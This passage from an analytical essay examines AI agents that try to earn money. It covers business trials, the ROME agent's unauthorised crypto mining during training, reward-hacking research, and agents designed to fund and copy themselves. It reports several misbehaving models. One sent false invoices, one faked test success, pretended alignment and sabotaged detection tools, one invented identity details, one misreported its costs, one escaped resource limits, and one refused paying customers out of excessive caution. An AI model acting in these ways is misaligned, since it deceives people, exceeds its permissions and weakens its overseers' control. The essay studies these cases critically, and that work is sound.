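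Sleeping also didn't save the agents any of their own money on model calls, because Bottleneck Labs paid for those on top of the $300. Muse's long sleep is therefore some evidence that it didn't want money in the behaviourist sense, since a system that did would have kept looking for another way to get it. It is less clear what the sleep shows about wanting in the interpretive sense, because an agent that wanted money but believed nothing would work would also do nothing.

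Someone could test this by waking the agent after an hour and offering it a small job for a guaranteed $20. It should accept if it had run out of ideas, but if it had treated its work as finished, it might decline or do the job and go straight back to sleep. The sleeping also makes Saul's 24 hours of effort look a little less impressive, because Saul's scaffold kept prompting it to continue.

### The cost of an agent for a day

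Bottleneck Labs published enough figures on its second trial to apply the break-even condition. Inference cost about $2,800, and the agents spent about $360 of their own money. Divided among seven agents over three days, that is

$$\frac{\$2{,}800 + \$360}{7 \times 3} \approx \$150 \text{ per agent per day}$$

Inference accounts for about $133 of this and the agents' purchases for about $17. The true average is somewhat higher because Bottleneck Labs stopped two of the agents early, leaving fewer than 21 full days of work. The sum also leaves out the computers and the hours people spent building the set-up and cleaning up afterwards.

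To cover $150 a day, an agent would have had to sell just over three of CodeProbe's cheapest checks a day, at $49 each. If all 11 visitors to the seven agents' websites had bought one, the $539 would have paid for about a sixth of the trial. Even if running the models had been free, the average agent would have lost $17 a day.

The invoices could have changed the result. Three days at the average cost come to about $450, and Quinn's invoices averaged $247, so two payments of that size from the 50 recipients would have more than covered the cost. The break-even condition doesn't require the agent to earn the money, so an agent could meet it by billing careless strangers, at least until they demanded refunds or Stripe closed the account.

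### Fifteen businesses on Pion

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs started Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench) on Pion, its platform for companies run by agents. Three models each came up with five businesses and ran them for 77 hours, starting with $1,000 per business. The agents' tools included a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe, web hosting and the ability to start helper agents (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

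The rules prohibited contacting strangers to sell them things, which excluded nearly everything Quinn and Grok had tried. Businesses had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and they couldn't sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. The models were not supposed to have any human help.

All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Combined loss | Average loss per business |
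|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 |

Still, 12 real customers paid a total of $825.91 for things that agents had devised, advertised and sold, a clear improvement on the summer's seven agents. Most of the revenue came from two of Fable's businesses. One sold printed funeral programmes at short notice, and the other prepared the energy reports that builders need for permits.

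Advertising was the main expense. The funeral business took in $338 from two orders and lost $503, so it must have spent about $841, or $420 for each $169 order. The energy report business took in $316 from four orders and lost $134, so it must have spent about $450, or $113 for each $79 order.

All 12 sales came through Google adverts. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's adverts led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had reached 4% with the same clicks and average order, its revenue would have been about $1,640. It spent about $1,710, so if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, each business would have lost only about $14. Fable now seems to have less difficulty running a business than turning visitors into buyers, which also depends on the product, the price and how trustworthy a three-day-old website looks.

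These losses don't include the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs hasn't published. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, inference cost $133 a day. At that rate, 77 hours would add about $430 to each business's loss. That is twice Fable's average loss, but it is only a rough guide because the models and the work were different. At that rate, an agent whose advertising broke even would still fall well short of covering its running costs.

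### First place without a sale

MMM-Bench ranks models by average profit, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least. A model that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three. Astra nearly did that, spending only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that Andon Labs thinks Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

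Astra was right to limit its advertising in this contest, since both models that advertised more heavily lost more money. An agent that wants profit but expects every advert to lose money will stop advertising, so Astra's limited advertising is consistent with a strong desire for profit and low expectations of adverts. A ranking by profit can't show which beliefs or desires led Astra to hold back.

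Other parts of Astra's behaviour are harder to explain by doubts about advertising. It turned away people who had already come to it ready to pay, because it read the rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly. One was an actor who played Santa and was available in time. Astra also wouldn't accept a website's terms of service on behalf of a business, and it filed 21 requests for human help. In these cases, its trained caution about rules and permissions seems to have overridden its assigned goal of making a profit.

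An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, did very well in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation where it didn't have to sign up for anything on a real website. This kind of caution probably reduces earnings much less there, which is one reason not to treat a high score in a simulation as a forecast of real income.

### Birth dates and promises

Many sign-up forms ask for a date of birth, which an AI agent doesn't have. Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do so, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon also promised customers things it didn't have yet. Faisal describes Neon as the most independent of the three because it completed tasks that the others passed to a human.

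Neon's independence thus came partly from entering false information. When a form is designed for a person to fill in, an honest agent has to stop and find a person. Its need for human help therefore depends on the form as much as on the model. Some companies have begun to offer services designed for agents, such as the virtual card that Saul failed to use, and honest agents will need less human help if more companies do so.

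Fable's refusal is consistent with caring about making money, just as Thorstad would like more money but wouldn't rob a bank. Fable declined one method and carried on with others, buying adverts and making 11 of the 12 sales. One would expect this from an agent whose trained disposition to be honest restricts how it pursues an assigned goal. Researchers could measure the strength of that disposition by increasing what the business loses when Fable refuses. It is easy to leave a form blank when it only gives access to a $20 discount. Nobody knows what Fable would do if the form were the only way to open a bank account and the business would close without one.

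Neon's promises might come from a desire for sales, or from the same eagerness to please that led Claudius to quote optimistic delivery dates. Researchers could test this by comparing what Neon promises potential customers with what it promises people who have already paid, or who are asking for a competitor and will never buy. If it promises them just as much, it probably isn't trying to make sales.

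The false birth dates have a simpler explanation. The task couldn't continue until a box on a form was filled in, and Neon may have filled it in as it would any other, without weighing money against honesty. Quinn did consider whether its invoices went too far. Only the models' reasoning could show whether Neon did anything similar, and even written reasoning doesn't always reliably show what drove a decision.

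### What three days can reveal

In a trial this short, every business pays its start-up costs and has almost no time to recover them. Readers quoted by 褚 made the same complaint about Saul's 24-hour trial, pointing out that founders usually need weeks or months to test a product, find customers and see whether they stay. One called the trial an advertisement because it was a single run with nothing to compare it to. The season may also have affected MMM-Bench's results, since several of its businesses were built around Christmas.

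The lack of profit is therefore weak evidence about how the same agents would do over a year, but it does count against the idea that a current model can be given $1,000 and left to produce a quick return. According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that the best models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

Short runs are better at revealing misconduct, because sending 50 false invoices takes very little time. Bottleneck Labs has shown that Qwen 3.8 will do this without being pushed to. But each model ran only once in the second trial, so it's unclear whether Qwen would send such invoices in most runs or whether that week's run was unusual. The agents that sent no false invoices may have been inactive rather than honest.

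There were also only five businesses per model. If the ten losses of Astra and Fable were split at random into two sets of five, the sets would differ in rank at least as clearly as the real ones about one time in ten. For Fable and Neon, this would happen about three times in ten. For each of the top two models, a single business accounts for around half of the losses. Another week could easily produce a different order, particularly between second and third place.

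The trials are short, which matters most when judging whether an agent is idle. After three days, an agent that is spending its first month building a reputation would look much like one that has given up. Over several months, the patient agent's sales should start to rise, while the other's would stay at zero.

### Three businesses that already had customers

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, avoids having to find its first customers by buying businesses that already have them. In July, Gil (2026) reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that Skyfall planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and gradually reduce human involvement. By November it had bought three small digital businesses and put them under the control of Steve-001, a network of agents with different jobs, such as engineering and finding new customers.

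*Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports mixed results, based on figures the company supplied. One business's monthly revenue has grown by 127.7%, another's is 3% lower than when the business was bought, and the third business is too new to judge.

The first figure is by far the most impressive result credited to any of these agents, but it is a percentage increase on an unstated amount. A business that took in $1,000 a month would now take in $2,277, and one that took in $50,000 would take in almost $114,000. The cost of Steve's model calls might use up the whole increase in the first case and very little of it in the second. An agent can also bring in revenue while losing money, as Fable did when it spent $1,700 to bring in $700.

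It is also unclear how much of the growth Steve caused. Skyfall AI calls Steve the world's first AI CEO and says in its press release that the businesses run autonomously, but also that a human owner sets the direction and makes the critical decisions. A new owner with a larger advertising budget could raise a neglected app's revenue without an AI system, and this app already had customers before Steve began running it. The best of three businesses will also often look good by chance. The slight fall at the second business, under the same system, is a reason to be careful about crediting Steve with the rise at the first.

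A smaller episode is easier to attribute to the agents. During an update to one of the websites, the growth agent assigned the work to the engineering agent, which sent it back, and the two kept passing it to each other. One of them lacked the access it needed. According to Stanciuc, Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent now steps in when two others disagree. If the account is accurate, the system found and fixed a fault in its own organisation, which Claudius and its boss Seymour never did, but this is little evidence of whether Steve can make money.

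Skyfall's earlier research is a reason for caution. In late 2025, the company found that people ran an amusement park in its simulator several times better than the leading language models did. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may have narrowed.

The company could measure what Steve contributes by buying several similar apps and assigning half to Steve and half to human managers with the same budget. It would need to publish both groups' profits after paying for wages and model calls. It should also count how often the human owner overruled Steve, because an owner who prevents one disastrous price cut may be responsible for most of a year's profit.

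## ROME, an agent that mined cryptocurrency without being asked

In December 2025 a research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that ROME had used some of the team's computers to mine cryptocurrency while learning to write software. Mining means running calculations that keep a cryptocurrency's network going, in return for new coins. ROME had no orders to make money, unlike the agents that Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs tested, which had such orders but lost money.

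### An alarm early one morning

In *Let It Flow*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe training ROME to do long programming jobs, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large codebase. ROME is a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. It worked in sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where it could run commands and code and see the results.

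The team first learned of the problem when Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations by their training servers. The violations included attempts to reach internal parts of the network, and some of the traffic looked like mining. The team suspected a badly configured system or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared their times with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it.

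Wang and colleagues report that the agent diverted graphics chips from training to mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer. No one had prompted it to do either, and its tasks did not require it to. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can lead an agent to take dangerous, unauthorised actions spontaneously.

The team then went through all its logs and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of limits that people had set, and untrustworthy conduct such as hiding a side objective. It built new training tasks with traps, such as an ordinary coding job in which the agent could take a shortcut by changing protected system files. Later training included examples of how to do these jobs safely, but the team reports no test of whether this stopped the mining. ROME went into commercial use. *The curious case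 of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026), a column in The Age, treats the decision to carry on as more important than the details of the mining.

The account of the incident is two paragraphs in a long paper about training methods. It omits the number of mining episodes, the tasks the agent was working on, the amount it mined and where the coins went. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions from Axios, which drew attention to the case in March with *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

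### How reward could strengthen an act nobody requested

Reinforcement learning can in principle produce such an act without anyone intending it. During training, the model attempts tasks many times, and its attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. An agent that can type commands can do most of what a programmer can do at a keyboard, so a few attempts may include something odd, such as starting a mining program.

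The program then scores the final result. ROME earned a positive reward only when its finished code passed every test. A miner running in the background would not change that score unless it interfered with the code.

Next, the program strengthens whatever came before the reward. Wang and colleagues divide each attempt into chunks, most of which end with the use of a tool. Chunk *k* receives the credit

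$$G_k = \gamma^{\Delta} \times R_{\text{final}}$$

where *R* is the reward at the end, Δ is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and γ is a discount of at most 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9, a successful attempt earns 1, and the agent starts a miner seven chunks before the end. The miner gets a credit of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. An edit that repaired the fault at the same point would get exactly as much, because the formula takes no account of what a chunk contributed.

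This isn't enough to make mining common, however, because training also reinforces successful attempts that don't include mining. Suppose that ten of 1,000 attempts include mining, and that half of all attempts succeed with or without it. Mining then appears in five of the 500 successes, or 1%, the same share as before. If eight of the ten mining attempts happened to succeed, the share would be 1.6%, and training would make mining slightly more likely. Luck this good comes about one time in 18, and equally bad luck is just as common. For mining to keep spreading, it would have to help the agent pass the tests or occur alongside another behavior that does. Mining might, for example, come from a general readiness to try things outside the instructions, which would sometimes get the agent past a broken installation and sometimes lead it to misuse a server.

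Finally, the strengthened tendency may carry over to tasks where it serves no purpose, because training adjusts the same weights for every task.

The published evidence on ROME supports only the first of these steps, that some attempts included mining. It doesn't show that those attempts earned more reward, that mining became more frequent as training went on, or that a habit from one task spread to others. The team found "no clear temporal pattern" in the alerts, which should have become more frequent if reward was steadily strengthening the behavior. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* goes beyond the evidence by presenting the mining as a way for the agent to get a high score.

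ROME may not have been the model responsible. A commenter in *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a forum discussion of the paper, noticed that the incident appears in the part about preparing training data, before the part about training. ROME learned partly from records of stronger models at work, including Claude and a larger Alibaba model. If one of those models did the mining while producing examples, ROME's own reinforcement learning played no part in it. But Wang and colleagues write that the behaviour arose under reinforcement learning, so the paper contains evidence for both explanations.

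### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments in which researchers controlled the training provide better evidence for the later steps. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs to the right and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers later moved it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end.

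The agent still handled the gaps and monsters well, but it used its skills to reach a different outcome from the one its developers had in mind. This is called "goal misgeneralisation". The two outcomes had always occurred together during training, so the reward could not distinguish between them. Soares made much the same point about birth control. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. The key-hoarding agent that Thorstad discusses comes from the same paper.

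CoinRun shows how a harmless-looking regularity in training can produce the wrong goal. A more recent experiment at Anthropic started with cheating. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, first trained a language model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then gave it reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where they knew cheating would work. The model learned to make the tests report success without completing the tasks.

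At about the point where the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave more on tests for quite different kinds of misconduct. When the researchers asked about its goals, its private reasoning in about half of its answers showed it pretending to be better behaved than it was. When they asked it to help with software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misconduct continued when it worked as an agent.

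When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. The reward and the cheating were nearly the same in both versions, but the instruction changed whether cheating counted as breaking the rules. This suggests that the cheating spread to other misconduct because a model that has learned to break rules in one setting seems more likely to break them in others.

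Something similar could have happened to ROME, though nobody has shown that it did. Wang and colleagues took precautions against rewarding cheating, such as keeping the test files out of the agent's reach until it had finished. But they also found that a fair number of the expert examples they collected passed their tests despite containing errors. If some of ROME's rewarded attempts also passed despite errors, it may have learned that results matter more than rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues had to introduce their model to cheating and pick tasks that allowed it, so their percentages don't show how often the effect occurs in ordinary training. They tested for sabotage, deceit and cooperation with attackers, but not for attempts to earn money.

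### Money as a means to finish the task

Many commentators took the mining as a sign that the agent wanted money for its task. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the mining to the old warning that systems with very different goals will all seek resources. The forum discussion's opening post claimed that the agent had "simply concluded" that money would help. Other readers objected that the paper attributes no such reasoning to the agent.

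The paper calls the events "instrumental side effects", which is hard to interpret because something done as a means to an end is normally not a side effect. It is also hard to see how a small amount of cryptocurrency could have helped the agent, since its tests checked whether code worked and money would not change the result.

This explanation would be much stronger if the agent's written reasoning just before the mining mentioned something it needed to pay for. It would also help to know whether the agent mined more in tasks where it could buy something, such as extra computing time, and whether it ever tried to spend what it mined.

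### Copying what people do with spare computers

Before reinforcement learning, ROME trained on code from about a million popular repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, and on command-line sessions from developers' forums. Some of this text very probably showed people setting up mining programs. People also mine on computers that aren't theirs. *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue*, a column, mentions investigations into mining at a Texas school district and Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. A model running on a powerful server with spare graphics chips might start mining simply by continuing the session as some people would.

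Live Science also suggests that the idea of mining came from the training data. The team could test this by searching that data for commands similar to those in the logs, and by running the same tasks on a version of ROME saved before reinforcement learning. If that version mined just as often, reward would not be needed to explain the mining.

### An accident of exploration

The agent may have just been trying things out, with its training text supplying the mining routine and the randomness of each attempt determining when the routine appeared. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the mining, which takes several correct steps, including getting the right program and giving it an address for the coins. If chance and imitation together explain it, the mining should be rare and scattered over unrelated tasks, and the agent should show no interest in what it had earned. The irregular alerts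 fit this explanation, but being confident in it would require a count of mining incidents for each type of task.

One critic in the forum discussion thought the available explanations left out the simple possibility that the agent decided for some strange reason that cryptocurrency "sounds neat" and went to get some. Such a whim would be a goal that nobody assigned, but it would not serve the task and might be gone by the next attempt.

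### A lasting goal of gaining resources

Each training task ran in its own sandbox, so a goal that lasted from one task to the next would have to be in the model's weights. An agent with such a goal might restart mining after someone stopped the program, look for other resources when mining failed, or store the coins where it could find them in a later task. It should also keep trying to mine even when the instructions clearly forbade it.

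Wang and colleagues report none of this. The alerts recurred over several runs, which could indicate a stable tendency, but a routine copied from the training text would also recur. The case is weaker evidence of wanting in the behaviourist sense than Saul's four attempts to pay for app testers, because there is no record of what the agent did when something blocked the mining.

A reader replying to sfv in *sfv's Shortform*, a forum thread about the incident, suggested that the agent might have installed a software package in which somebody had hidden malicious code. The reader took the connection to an outside computer as evidence against a larger plan by the agent, because an agent already working inside Alibaba's cloud has little use for such a connection, while a criminal who wants to get in from outside has a great deal.

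### Somebody else's miner

If that happened, the agent was careless, and a person wanted the money. ITPro's *Alibaba ECS instances targeted in new cryptojacking campaign* describes hackers who broke into Alibaba's cloud servers to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Criminals have also begun to reach computers through AI agents. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports that China's cybersecurity agency has warned about add-ons for AI systems that trick users into running mining software.

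The team ruled out an ordinary break-in because the traffic coincided with the agent's own actions. But the timestamps would match equally well if the agent had installed a malicious package that started mining just afterwards. Telling these cases apart would require logs that show whether the agent wrote or chose the mining program itself, or only installed something that contained it.

The address that received the coins would be especially informative. If it belonged to a known criminal group, the agent was probably a victim. An address copied from a programming tutorial would point to imitation, since the agent could never have collected the money. If the agent had created a new address and kept its private key, the explanations in which it wanted money would be much more plausible.

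### A second account of what happened

An explanation that a commenter attributes to Alibaba makes the story harder to assess. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* reproduces the statement, which appeared on X after the news coverage. According to the statement, a model was asked to find out why a server's processor was unusually busy, and it went beyond its instructions by simulating a miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". Everything reportedly stayed inside an isolated sandbox and had no effect outside it.

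This conflicts with the paper, in which the behaviour crossed the boundaries of the sandbox, took graphics chips away from training and reached an outside computer. The two accounts may describe different episodes. If they describe the same one, the agent was probably producing a suspicious process because somebody wanted one, rather than trying to make money. Andon Labs' vending agent did something similar when it invented a safety inspection report that a co-founder had asked for.

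Other critics question the paper's text. According to the forum discussion, an employee of Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, ran the paper through its detector. The detector classified most of the paper as human-written but the account of the incident as AI-written. Commenters disagreed about how far to trust such detectors. Even a correct result would not mean that the events were invented, because researchers often use a model to polish their English. But it would make the exact wording less informative, which matters because much of the debate has been about the word "instrumental".

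*The Side Effect*, a blog post about the incident, reports that a prediction market gave the paper's account a probability of 45%. At least one market on the question was due to resolve in the paper's favour if no significant evidence against it appeared, so its price partly reflected how likely such evidence was to emerge, as well as how likely the account was to be true.

### What a single incident can establish

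If the paper is accurate, a language model in training can take steps that would bring in money even though no prompt mentions it. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that agents never do such things unless told to. The people watching the training records noticed nothing until the firewall raised an alarm, so a developer who monitors only whether the agent passes its tests could miss this kind of behavior.

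A single case can't show how common the behaviour is. ROME's training drew on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. If ten attempts had included mining, the rate would be about one in 100,000, and a strange passage in the training text could easily explain it. A rate that rose from zero to 1% during training would be far more worrying. The paper's two paragraphs on the mining are consistent with either possibility.

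It also cannot show that reward caused the mining, because there was no comparison. MacDiarmid and colleagues could connect cheating to other misconduct because they measured both as training progressed and then changed one instruction. *Unintended subgoals*, a web page that lists ROME as an example, records the objection that such cases are only "specification gaming", in which a system finds an unintended shortcut to its reward. That term fits the model in Anthropic's experiment well but fits ROME badly, since nobody has shown that mining was a shortcut to anything the training rewarded.

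The mining probably didn't make economic sense either, because graphics chips usually earn less by mining than they cost to run. Mining on them is profitable mainly when someone else pays for the computing, as Alibaba did here. An agent that had to buy its own computing would have a good reason to do something else.

Researchers could make the missing comparison without much difficulty if Alibaba kept copies of the model from different stages of training. They could give each copy the original tasks several hundred times, on a closed network with an imitation mining service, and count how often it mined. If later copies mined more often, that would suggest training was strengthening the habit, particularly if there was no such rise when the same training penalised mining. Researchers could then block the imitation service halfway through an attempt. An agent that had only been copying a routine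 would probably go back to its assigned task, while one that wanted the coins would look for another way to get them.

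## Agents meant to pay for their own running

Alibaba paid for the computing that ROME used to mine cryptocurrency, and sponsors paid for the model calls in nearly all the business trials. Qu and colleagues consider agents that would cover these costs from their own earnings. Such an agent could keep running after the person who started it lost interest or disappeared. Qu and colleagues argue that these agents could exist soon and that people should prepare for them now.

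### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- **Operational independence.** It can carry out tasks, such as running programs and using online services, without a person overseeing it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy.** It can acquire, manage and spend enough money or computing to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence.** It can move or copy itself between computers, which makes it hard for any one company or government to shut it down.
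- **Adaptive capability.** It can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

An agent could have all four properties and still be pursuing an assigned goal.

Qu and colleagues expect agents to gain the properties in stages, which they divide into four levels.

| Level | What has to be true | What could still stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | It can do long tasks using a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws access |
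| 2. Self-funding | It controls money, can buy services and meets the break-even condition | Its host shuts it down, however much money it has |
| 3. Persistent through copies | New copies start up faster than people shut them down | Its way of earning stops working |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | It can also change its own strategies and code, and check that the changes work | No single organisation can |

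Saul and Luna had bank accounts, but they were still at the first level because their sponsors supplied the money and the computing. An agent with plenty of money but no income would not be at the second level either, because it would only be spending money it had been given.

Meeting the condition for the third level doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose that copies start up and shut down at random, with four starting on average for every three that stop. By a standard result in probability, a family that begins with one copy still dies out three times in four, because a few early shutdowns can end it. If it begins with ten copies, the chance falls to about 6%.

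An agent could also skip the second level and reach the third by running on computers that somebody else pays for. Qu and colleagues mention botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, as an example of rare software with lasting effects. Because a botnet never has to break even, the losses that agents have made in business are more reassuring about honest agents than about dishonest ones.

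### Success on freelance projects

Some of the evidence Qu and colleagues cite doesn't support their claim that such agents are near. They acknowledge that the best agent completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance work. The best score has since risen. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

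The index consists of 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including floor plans, animated adverts and 3D models. The average project took a person 28.9 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Trained reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Better models probably explain much of the rise, but the agents also had more resources. In the original tests, they could spend up to $30 per project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and had up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised its work before submission.

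These figures give a rough idea of whether freelancing could support an agent. The average project was worth $632.60. If Fable 5 succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, it would earn 15.8% of that, or about $100, per attempt. If it spent its full $150 limit every time, it would need a success rate of about 24% to break even. It probably spent less, because the Center for AI Safety set the limit high enough for most projects to finish below it. But the median project was worth only $200, from which the agent could expect about $32.

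An agent could do better by choosing work that models do well. Early successes in the index were mostly in a few areas, such as sound effects, logos and written reports. Qu and colleagues reply to doubts about income by pointing out that an agent only has to be profitable in a narrow field, or some of the time. This is a good reply, but if a model does a job cheaply and well, clients can use the model themselves instead of paying the agent.

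To choose well, the agent also has to know which of its work is good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened each piece of work and decided whether a client would accept it. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a badly malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. An unsupervised agent that judged its own work as poorly as the AI judge did would submit a lot of work that clients would reject, and its ratings on a freelancing site would soon suffer.

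The index also leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on such tests wouldn't show that AI could do a whole digital job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Every project in the index comes with a customer, whereas finding customers was the main difficulty in the trials with real bank accounts.

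### Two thousand blog posts

Qu and colleagues also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. Their source is a LinkedIn post by the person who built the agent, and they don't say how much it cost to run.

One recent model, MiniMax M2.5, can reportedly run for about a dollar an hour. At that rate, a week of continuous running costs $168, which would leave the blogging agent with $32 before any other expenses. One profitable week is weak evidence that the income will last, particularly when it comes from mass-produced posts that a website may remove.

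The separate parts of a self-sovereign agent mostly exist, and the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% took less than a year, so an agent that funds itself in some narrow trade could appear soon. The fourth level looks further off. Qu and colleagues themselves write that reliability over long periods and safe changes to an agent's own code are unsolved problems, and that larger models alone won't solve them.

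### Six agents with $600 each

One widely shared story seems to describe an agent that has already reached the second level. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each and left them alone. Five ran out of money and shut down, while the sixth, Sami, was still supporting itself five months later by looking for paid work and selling books. Enterprise DNA warns that its information comes from a single thread on X.

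The researchers, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), give a quite different account in *OpenLife*. They write that none of the six agents earned enough to keep itself running before its $600 ran out. On 9 May 2026, about six weeks after Sami started, the team began paying the agents a "basic income" of $15 a day. Sami survived because people kept paying for it. The others seem to have survived too. The paper analyses all six up to 11 June, and a post on Sami's blog from around August, *What It's Like When the Paper Is Submitted* (samiopenlife), mentions that two of them were due to edit a video.

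The goal of staying alive came at least partly from the researchers. They built the agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose standard prompt described the agent as a personal assistant and included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or resources. In late April they removed these instructions and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents then did much more without anyone messaging them first. Masumori and colleagues made other changes too, so they can't say how much of the increase came from the new wording. Restoring the old instructions for three of the six agents would help measure this.

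Sami tried several ways to earn money. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife lists two publishing sites that blocked Sami's accounts, a third that limited how often it could post, a marketplace that rejected all its bids, and another that never produced a job. Sami later put its essays on sale as a book. These attempts are fairly good evidence of wanting in the behaviourist sense, but what Sami wanted is less clear, since it also spent much of its time on essays and a chat room for AI agents that earned nothing. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that solves an assigned problem well is much worse at finding and solving the problems that would help it survive.

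The book first sold in mid-June, on day 85, for $5. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first money any of the agents earned on its own. Sami's blog mentions an earlier $50 payment for building a bot, but the paper excludes tasks the researchers assigned, which may be why it doesn't count that job. The $5 sale left $3.55 after fees, according to samiopenlife's *The Return Circuit*. By mid-August Sami had sold 11 books for a total of $55, samiopenlife reports in *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*.

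If the fees and the allowance stayed the same, Sami kept about $39 from its books over eight weeks, or roughly 5% of the $800 or so it cost to run in that time.

An AI agent's books can sell while it is switched off, and Sami learned of its first sale about a day late. If sales had held up, Sami could therefore have broken even by running a twentieth as much. But sales might have fallen, because its daily writing probably attracted its readers. Still, an agent can break even by doing almost nothing, so a claim that an agent funds itself means little unless it also states roughly how much the agent does.

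Sami's accounts of its costs are unreliable. In *What $15 a Day Buys You*, samiopenlife put them at $870 by day 58, based on $15 a day. Three weeks later, the blog gave a total of $2,370, based on $30 a day from the start. The paper's figures suggest the total was about $1,100 by then. An agent's statements about its finances need checking as much as its statements about what it wants.

Besides paying the bills, people created accounts, repaired faults and made changes that the agents asked for. At first a timer woke Sami every five minutes, and Sami used up most of its daily budget waking to find nothing to do, until the researchers lengthened the interval. *Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026) describes how they gave Sami other servers when GitHub banned it in its first week. One of the researchers also set up the shop and the payments for Sami's books. Masumori and colleagues explain that much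 of this help was necessary because websites are designed for human users.

### Asking strangers for money

Sami also asked for donations on its web page, where on day four it gave a cryptocurrency wallet address and told visitors that every dollar would extend its running time. Other agents have been more aggressive. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports that agents are asking people for $20 and saying they will be shut down without it, sometimes while pretending to be children.

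Qu and colleagues rule out only a fixed human sponsor, so an agent funded by small gifts from many people could meet their definition. But appeals for gifts should work less well as they become more common. iLands, a network where people create agents meant to socialise and earn, counted 77,508 active agents in October 2026. Its website features one that licensed the rights to two songs for $100, another whose novel got its first paying reader, and a third, Pip, that emailed a philosopher to ask for work and got a paid commission. If these are among the best results from so many agents, the typical agent presumably earns close to nothing.

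### Who can hold the money

Only a legal person can own a bank account, meaning either a human or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and be sued. An AI agent is neither, so the accounts that Saul and Luna used had to belong to someone else, and Truth Terminal needed a foundation with human custodians before it could enter into contracts.

Using a cryptocurrency wallet requires only a key, a long secret number. Any person or program that has the key can move the money, and the network doesn't check whether a human is involved. Qu and colleagues therefore treat such wallets as essential for a self-sovereign agent. They note that some companies already accept cryptocurrency for model calls and cloud computing.

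If the menu agent held the key to a wallet containing $500, it could spend the money but would not own it, because it would have no legal right to the money that a court could protect. In a dispute, the court would presumably look for a person or company with a claim, such as the agent's developer or a customer who had paid for a menu and never received it.

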